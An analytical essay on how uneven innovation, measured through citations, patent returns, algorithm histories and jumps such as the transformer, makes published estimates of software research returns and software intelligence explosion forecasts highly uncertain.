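Citations measure attention, so fields could share the same citation curve even if advances are larger in some fields than in others. Hanson himself noted that this would happen if citations depended only on an advance's rank within its field. He thought this unlikely and asked for clear evidence that the sizes of advances vary across fields.

Golosovsky's 2021 paper *Universality of citation distributions*, which has nearly the same title as the original study, describes a mechanism that makes the objection more plausible. In his model, some researchers find a paper directly and others copy it from the reference lists of papers they have read, so each citation can lead to more. Papers differ in their "fitness", or appeal to readers, and he finds nearly the same distribution of fitness in physics, economics and mathematics. The common curve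 may therefore reflect how researchers choose what to cite more than how much each paper improved its field.

A patent's economic value can also differ greatly from its citation count. IESE Business School describes a 2002 Coca-Cola patent for adding carbon dioxide to drinks on demand. The patent received four citations in a decade but ranked in the top 1% of its technological class by economic value.

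Another reply is that a system may need many small insights and improve very little until the last one is in place, as *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on the debate, points out. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, where many separate improvements each added nothing to the yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. In such a case, citations to the individual insights would look ordinary even though performance had jumped.

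Critics have also offered image recognition as a counterexample. Error rates on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by more than ten percentage points in four years, mainly because researchers scaled up one type of neural network. Hanson answered that this progress looks less unusual after accounting for the extra hardware and other resources, and that some part of any large field is always moving faster than the rest.

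The series by Hernandez and Brown partly supports him, because it accounts for computation and its five steps after AlexNet are fairly even. But it starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems, which is the advance that impressed the critics most.

### Patents, algorithms and technological records

Data on patents and other inventions cover financial returns as well as citations. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) reports that the top 10% of each sample accounted for 48% to 93% of total returns. A related paper by Scherer et al. describes eight samples, with reward measured by profits, royalties or market value. Two of the samples cover new drugs sold in the United States, one with 98 drugs from the 1970s and the other with 66 from 1980 to 1984.

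Scherer and Harhoff conclude that the total return on even a large portfolio of projects varies substantially. They advise policymakers to judge a research programme by its few big successes and to tolerate many failures. For a forecaster, this variability means that a programme's average return is uncertain even after many projects.

Returns are more concentrated than citations. Golosovsky cites a lognormal fit for US patent citations that would give the top tenth 43% of the total, less than the lowest share Scherer and Harhoff found for returns. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) estimated a tail index of 3 to 5 for patent citations but only about 0.7 for financial returns, low enough to make the average infinite. Citations may therefore greatly understate how uneven innovations are in value.

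The distribution of value also seems to vary between fields more than the common citation curve would suggest. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* summarises Schankerman's 1998 study of four technology groups. A lognormal distribution fitted all four best, but value rose most sharply towards the top among mechanical and electronics patents. Hanson asked for this kind of evidence, although financial returns also depend on market size and the seller's strength, as in Coca-Cola's case.

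The history of algorithms is a closer comparison to software efficiency. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one kind of problem, through textbooks and research papers. They measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them.

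Many of these gains depend on scale. Replacing an algorithm that needs n² steps with one that needs n·log₂(n) yields a gain of about 100-fold for a problem of size 1,000 and about 50,000-fold for one of size one million. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which grows with scale, therefore has ordinary precedents in computing. But the survey mainly compares families with one another, so it can't directly show how uneven progress was within any one family.

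Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Because the researchers were searching for sudden jumps, their sample probably overstates how common such jumps are.

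*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, draws on this work to argue that large jumps are rare where people have already worked hard to improve the measure in question. It also gives a theoretical reason. If progress requires solving several problems together, the unsolved ones still limit it after a breakthrough on one. If different solutions can replace each other, total progress is smoother because it is the sum of many partly independent contributions. The report accepts that a large enough paradigm shift could make this history a poor guide.

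### Sudden leads and short records

The debate often conflates two questions. The first is whether innovations in AI are more uneven than those in other fields, which matters for judging how likely sudden leads are. The second is whether they are uneven enough to make a short record of progress unreliable, which could be true even if innovations in every field were equally uneven.

A large innovation doesn't always give its discoverer a lead. The transformer was a very large step, but its inventors published it, and most language researchers adopted it within a few years. A lead depends as much on secrecy and how long competitors need to catch up as on the size of the step. For estimating average growth, it makes no difference whether competitors copied the innovation, because the record contains only one event of that size either way.

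A field can have no historic discontinuities and still be too uneven for a precise estimate of average growth from ten years of data. Grace and colleagues measured jumps in years of ordinary progress. By that measure, a tenfold jump in the earlier example, with steady growth of 0.3 a year, equals 7.7 years. That is far below a century, yet two such jumps per decade are enough to make average growth very hard to estimate. Stockfish's switch to a neural network brought little more than a year of progress at its average rate.

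The table shows how many innovations an analyst would need to estimate average progress as precisely as with one hundred innovations of equal size. It assumes that innovations arrive independently at random, and that their log increments are lognormally distributed and as unequal as citations or financial returns.

| Log increments as unequal as | Share of the top tenth | Innovations needed |
|---|---|---|
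| US patent citations | 43% | 340 |
| Citations on the common curve | 44% | 370 |
| Returns in the least concentrated sample | 48% | 460 |
| Returns in the most concentrated sample | 93% | 200,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, since heavy tails in improvement factors become much milder in logarithms. But even if innovations are only as unequal as ordinary citations, the relative standard error of total progress in a decade with 20 innovations is 43%, compared with 22% if they are equal in size. For the naive estimate of r = 1.5, the larger figure gives a standard error of about 0.64, so the usual interval easily includes 1. *Lumpiness* makes a similar point about sudden leads, and considers whether ordinary lumpiness might be enough to explain them too.

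The speedrun's 76 improvements are about as uneven as citations. The experimental division of language-model progress is more unusual. It has about nine named changes, and the transformer accounts for 72% of the log gain. If the sizes of nine innovations followed the common citation curve, one of them would reach that share in only about 2% of records. If the transformer's gain were 32-fold, as in the estimates from published papers, its share would be 60%, which one innovation would reach in about 6% of records.

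That is some evidence that language modelling has been more uneven than usual, but it depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Suppose the top tenth of innovations held 70% of the total, which is near the middle of the range for financial returns. Then in more than a tenth of records with nine innovations, a single innovation would hold at least 72% of the total. Researchers also chose to study language models after the transformer had succeeded, and a field picked for its breakthrough will tend to look more uneven than a typical one.

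## What uneven progress does to published estimates of research returns

Most published estimates of the returns to software research (r) don't account for uneven progress. The best known are Erdil and colleagues' estimates for four fields of software other than chess. For chess, they had hundreds of measurements and a model with jumps, but for each of the other fields they had only a single average growth rate. The estimate for one of those fields, computer vision, became the starting point for later forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research.

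### Four estimates from four growth rates

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Naive r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

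SAT solvers decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as limited materials. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and the series measures how much practice a program needs to master Atari games. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the different authors who had published on each subject.

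Some of the growth rates are rough. The highest r in the table, for SAT solvers, depends on a two-year doubling time that nobody measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it by combining Moore's law, under which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

One growth rate isn't enough to determine β, λ, θ and the size of the noise, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values (the prior) and narrows it with data. Their prior gave a 90% chance that r lay between 0.027 and 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed this 1,400-fold range to a threefold one for computer vision and a thirteenfold one for linear programming.

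Much of that precision comes from the assumptions. Under the prior, efficiency and research input typically both grow exponentially at a steady rate, in which case r equals the naive ratio. The model's noise is normally distributed, without jumps, although Erdil and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that leaving out jumps can bias the results. They also say that their intervals understate the real uncertainty, and that the estimates have little value if the model is wrong.

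The record-holding image classifiers after AlexNet give a rough idea of how much jumps could matter. Their log increments have an effective number of 3.8. If progress in computer vision was that uneven, and innovations arrived independently, the naive estimate of 1.45 has a standard error of about 0.74. The 90% interval is then about 0.2 to 2.7, compared with the published 0.8 to 2.4, even without allowing for errors in the count of researchers. A normal approximation is crude with so few events, but the lower end of the published interval is clearly much less secure than it appears.

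### From computer vision to forecasts of AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of hardware once AI systems did all AI research. In their model, as in the simple one described earlier, it would if r exceeded 1.

Their evidence includes the four estimates above and the lower one for chess. They also compare the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They raise their estimate because post-training and new capabilities add gains that measurements of training efficiency leave out. Their best guess is about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

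Eth and Davidson stress that their argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps in AI capabilities. The feedback loop they describe doesn't, but the growth rates they use in it include any jumps that occurred while researchers were measuring.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns the computer vision estimate into a single median through a chain of adjustments:

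| Adjustment | Calculation | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | judgement | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Gains become harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for image recognition. The starting value of 1.4 is based on a doubling time of nine months, while the AlexNet series, which tracks the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy, gives 16 months. Multiplying by 9/16 in effect replaces the faster growth rate with the slower one.

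Forethought then assumes r is uniformly distributed on a log scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which implies a 58% chance that it exceeds 1. In the simulations, automated research has about a 60% chance of producing at least three years of AI progress at recent rates in a single year, and about a 20% chance of producing at least ten.

Any proportional error in the original growth rate carries through these adjustments to the final estimate. This is true even of the last step, a subtraction, because the amount subtracted was calculated as about 30% of r. If the measured log growth were too high by just over a fifth, the corrected median would fall below 1.

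Epoch AI's 2026 reassessment makes two corrections that have opposite effects on estimates of r. One is that software efficiency probably grows about tenfold a year, not threefold, which Epoch AI says should raise the estimates several-fold. But r depends on the logarithm of that growth factor, and ln 10 is only 2.1 times ln 3, so r would roughly double if the research input stayed the same. Doubling r throughout Forethought's range would raise the chance that it exceeds 1 from 58% to about 90%.

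The other correction concerns training compute. Existing models treat software progress as the product of research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Epoch AI knows of none that account for gains from using old innovations in ever larger training runs. If much past progress came from such gains, these models overstate how much researchers contributed, and their estimates of r are too high. On balance, Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before the review, though it doesn't think the compute bottleneck rules one out.

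### Multiplying r by 0.12

How much r should fall depends on how an analyst treats the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The naive estimate of r is proportional to the log growth of software efficiency. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, those two innovations account for 88% of the log gain between 2012 and 2023, so leaving them out multiplies r by 0.12.

If research input to language models grew 100-fold over those 11 years, the extrapolated 3,360-fold gain would give r = ln(3,360)/ln(100) = 8.12/4.61, or about 1.8.

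| Treatment of the two innovations | Multiplier | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both in full | 1 | 1.8 |
| Leave out Chinchilla scaling | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Measure the gains at 2017 levels of compute | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| Leave out the transformer | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Leave out both | 0.12 | 0.2 |

With a multiplier of 0.12, r would have to start above 8.3 to stay above 1. Even the top of the widest interval in the four fields, 6.9 for SAT solvers, is too low. The top of Forethought's range would fall from 3.6 to 0.43, so no value in that range would allow acceleration.

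The 0.12 depends on the experimental extrapolation. Using a regression on released models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain and Chinchilla scaling a 1.75-fold to 4-fold gain, out of a total of 22,000-fold. With these figures, leaving out both multiplies r by about 0.7.

### Does the remaining progress show diminishing returns?

MIT's FutureTech laboratory presented the experimental results in a forum post, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and readers argued in the comments about how to treat the two innovations. One commenter favored setting them aside because neither was a very big change when it appeared, and both became important because hardware and budgets grew. Without that growth, the commenter argued, software improvements alone would produce an "intelligence damp squib". The commenter added that the other improvements suggest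 the field is already seeing diminishing returns, but conceded that the sample is small.

Improvements can be small without diminishing. A field that improved by 9% every year with a constant number of researchers would show no diminishing returns. Supporting the commenter's reading would require the dates of the smaller innovations and the research effort behind them, and the ablations don't measure that effort.

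Removing the largest observations after seeing the data can also bias r downward. Suppose a field has nine innovations whose log increments follow an exponential distribution, which is fairly mild unevenness. The two largest account for 52% of the total on average. Routinely dropping them would roughly halve r, even though they came from the same process as the rest.

Progress since the transformer also looks faster when improvements in data are included. In the experiment by Patel and Han, which excluded both the move from LSTMs and the Kaplan mistake, newer data and model recipes together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year from 2019 to 2025. If research input grew by 52% a year, as in the example above, r would be 1.1 rather than 0.2. This estimate is based on test scores and the other experiments measured loss, so the two estimates aren't interchangeable. But the estimate of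 0.2 covers a list of improvements that leaves out most of the gains from data.

Dropping the jumps makes most sense in a short-term forecast. If large innovations arrive about twice in 11 years, a single year has an 83% chance of containing none, so the ordinary pace is the best guess for that year. This reasoning gets weaker if automated research speeds up discovery. A calendar year with ten times the usual pace of research would have only a 16% chance of containing no large innovations.

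### Keeping the jumps, with a sample of two

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that if two changes account for nearly all the progress, there is no telling what a third would do. This is a fair reason to keep the transformer in the record, since it came out of research, but a much weaker reason to think that r is high, because it doesn't establish how often to expect such a change.

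Two arrivals in 11 years give a rate of 0.18 a year. The exact 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.022 to 0.66, a thirtyfold range. At the lower end, only 2.5% of 11-year periods would contain two or more arrivals, and at the upper end only 2.5% would contain two or fewer. In the example with 100-fold growth in research input, this range corresponds to values of r between 0.4 and 5.8. This range of r is too narrow, because the calculation treats the average size of a jump and the ordinary pace of progress as known.

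The interval also depends on what counts as an arrival. Chinchilla scaling corrected a mistake in how developers trained transformers, so one could reasonably count the two as a single innovation. With one arrival in 11 years, the top of the interval is 220 times the bottom. If reasoning models count as a third arrival and the record extends through 2024, the ratio falls to 14. Narrowing the ratio to two would take about 35 arrivals, or 190 years at the observed rate of two arrivals in 11 years.

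Whether future research can find more large innovations also depends on how much compute is available for testing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent innovation can look modest in small experiments, so researchers with limited compute may not recognise it. Chinchilla scaling looks modest at small scale, with almost no gain at 10^19 operations, but the transformer does not.

In a software intelligence explosion, compute would be fixed but already very large, so automated researchers could still run a few experiments at full scale. Eth and Davidson suggest that the researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. That works for an innovation whose advantage grows smoothly from a small scale. It would miss an innovation that doesn't help,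 or does harm, until training runs become large.

### How much of the gain belongs to growing compute?

A compromise is to credit researchers with the gains their innovations produced when they appeared and attribute the rest to larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Mixture-of-experts models add a twofold gain by their estimate, and Chinchilla scaling adds almost nothing at that size, so the total is 154-fold instead of 3,360-fold. In logs this is 62% of the original gain, which lowers r in the example from 1.8 to 1.1.

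The comparison in Forethought's 2026 essay also lowers the estimate of r. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven, which multiplies r by 0.54.

Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction of almost exactly this size, a factor of 9/16 (0.56) to account for hardware of a fixed scale. Forethought reasoned that researchers had been picking the easy gains at each new scale of compute. That mechanism is slightly different, but both adjustments remove the part of past progress that depended on growing compute, so applying both in full would probably count much of the same effect twice. Someone who accepts the experimental results therefore has less reason to lower the 1.2 than the multiplier of 0.12 suggests.

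Crediting compute still leaves the estimate reliant on one event. The transformer accounts for 86% of the log gain in the 154-fold total. Without the transformer, r in the example falls to 0.15.

Even if compute stopped growing, future innovations might also not be small. In the extrapolation, replacing LSTMs with transformers brings a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, even with the Kaplan rule. If researchers had discovered the transformer only in 2023, most of that gain would have arrived at once, with no further growth in training runs. Compute has since risen well beyond that level, so a scale-dependent innovation that researchers have missed could be worth more when they find it than it would have been in 2017.

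Forethought argues that scale dependence can raise or lower a forecast. Slower past progress at fixed compute suggests slower progress in future. But if each new level of compute makes different algorithms worthwhile, past progress is a poorer guide to what remains to be found at today's level. The second argument mainly widens the range of possible futures, and nobody has evidence about how many such algorithms exist.

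### Medians, trimming and leaving out one innovation

Long-run growth depends on the average, including the jumps, so a median or trimmed mean is unsuitable for estimating r. Statisticians often use a median, or drop the highest and lowest observations before averaging, to make estimates more stable when there are extreme values. In the lumpy decade, two innovations supply nine tenths of the log gain. The median quarter implies r = 0.16, while the decade's actual growth gives 1.5. The median correctly describes an ordinary quarter, but it leaves out the jumps that produced most of the decade's thousandfold gain.

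Splitting the record into blocks and taking the median of their averages does no better here. With five two-year blocks and two jumps, at least three blocks contain no jump, so the median again leaves out the jumps. Trimming is easier to justify when it removes errors, such as a wrong release date or a faulty test score, than when it removes innovations.

A median can also be unstable. Eth and Davidson base their r of about 4 for algorithms in general on the median family, which improved by 28% a year. Nearly half of the families had hardly improved, and about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, so the median sits near the border between the two groups. A slightly different selection of families could have put both the median and r close to zero.

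Leaving out one innovation at a time is more informative, because it shows how much the estimate depends on each one. Forethought's chain of adjustments is a good test case, since the factor of 9/16 makes its result proportional to the log gain in the AlexNet series. The median r falls from 1.2 to about 0.7 without GoogLeNet, about 0.9 without MobileNet v1, about 1 without ShuffleNet v1 or without EfficientNet, and about 1.1 without ShuffleNet v2. Removing GoogLeNet, a single network from 2014, is therefore enough to change the median forecast from automated research speeding up to automated research slowing down.

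These figures are a sensitivity check, not a confidence interval. Leaving out an innovation can only lower r, and there is no record of large innovations that nearly happened that could be added instead. One way to restore the balance is to also calculate r with an innovation counted twice. In the language-model example, r is 0.5 without the transformer, 1.8 with it, and 3.0 with a second innovation of the same size. However, removing the transformer while keeping Chinchilla scaling makes little sense.

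### Jump models and the bootstrap

An explicit jump model deals with the small number of events most directly, because it estimates the ordinary pace, the frequency of jumps and their size separately. It can also use outside information. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior for a Poisson rate, two jumps in 11 years give a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.58 a year. That is a 15-fold range, compared with a thirtyfold range from the same data without the prior.

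A prior based on other technologies could narrow the range further, but the analyst would have to decide which fields resemble AI. The comparison of citations, patents and algorithms showed how much that choice matters. The analyst also has to choose a distribution for jump sizes, and two events provide almost no evidence of its shape. A jump model is still better than one without jumps because readers can see these assumptions and change them.

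The bootstrap only resamples the observed increments, which seems to avoid such choices but means that no sample can contain a jump larger than the largest one observed. For the 40 quarters of the lumpy decade, about 13% of the samples would contain neither jump, while others would contain one of them several times. If a decade had no jumps, none of its samples would either, and the bootstrap estimate would look very precise even though this is the case where it is furthest from the truth.

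If the increments have infinite variance, more data don't solve the problem. The statistician K. B. Athreya proved in 1987 that the ordinary bootstrap of the average then fails even as the record grows without limit. The spread of the resampled averages never converges to the correct spread, because it keeps depending on the few largest values in the record. Drawing samples much smaller than the record can fix this in theory, but a record of 10 or 11 years is far too short.

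The log increments in software are unlikely to have infinite variance, as the earlier arithmetic on heavy tails showed. But dividing λ by β to get r can still make the standard error of r infinite. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 bootstrap samples of US productivity data, they got a standard error of 17.4 for an r estimate of 0.245. They explain that the true standard error should be infinite, because the estimates of λ and β are both roughly normally distributed and their ratio can become arbitrarily large when β is close to zero.

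In six of the 100 samples λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Keeping only the samples with a positive λ reduced the standard error from 17.4 to 0.056. The exclusion is reasonable, but a standard error that shrinks 300-fold when the analyst drops a few samples isn't a useful summary. The percentiles of r, or a plot of the λ estimates against the β estimates, would show the uncertainty better. The naive method avoids this problem as long as research input clearly grew.

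### Wider tails toward a runaway and toward a stall

Analysts don't know how often jumps arrive on average, and even if they did, they couldn't predict how many will arrive in a given period. Simply lowering r in a forecast because the record is uneven accounts for neither uncertainty. The record may contain more jumps than average, which would make the estimate of r too high, or fewer, which would make it too low.

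Suppose automated research runs eight times as fast as before, which is Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, and that jumps also arrive eight times as often. One calendar year then contains eight years' worth of research and, at the observed rate, 1.45 jumps on average. For simplicity, suppose also that every jump is a 36-fold gain, the geometric mean of the gains from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and that research doesn't accelerate further during the year.

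Under a smooth forecast with the same average growth, efficiency would rise about 370-fold over the year. If progress comes in jumps, there is a 23% chance that the year has none and efficiency only doubles. There is also an 18% chance of three or more jumps, which would raise efficiency over 90,000-fold. Both outcomes can occur with the same average rate and the same research effort.

Through the feedback loop, efficiency gains then change the pace of later research. In the simplest model, that pace is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β, with λ reduced to allow for the fixed supply of compute. At Forethought's median values, where r is 1.2, a 36-fold jump makes later progress about 20% faster. If gains became harder to find twice as quickly, r would be 0.6 and the same jump would cut the later pace by about half. In this model, a jump brings on the acceleration or slowdown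 much sooner but doesn't determine which one occurs.

Forethought acknowledges that assuming smooth trends makes extreme outcomes in both directions look less likely than they are. Its model doesn't allow for a radical new paradigm, or for the current one to stop yielding gains soon after full automation. A wider range for r would cover some of this uncertainty, but each simulated future would still follow a smooth curve. If progress comes in jumps, it can look stalled and then surge. In the example above, there would be a 48% chance of no jump in the first six months of automated research, so slow progress then would be weak evidence that the feedback loop had failed.
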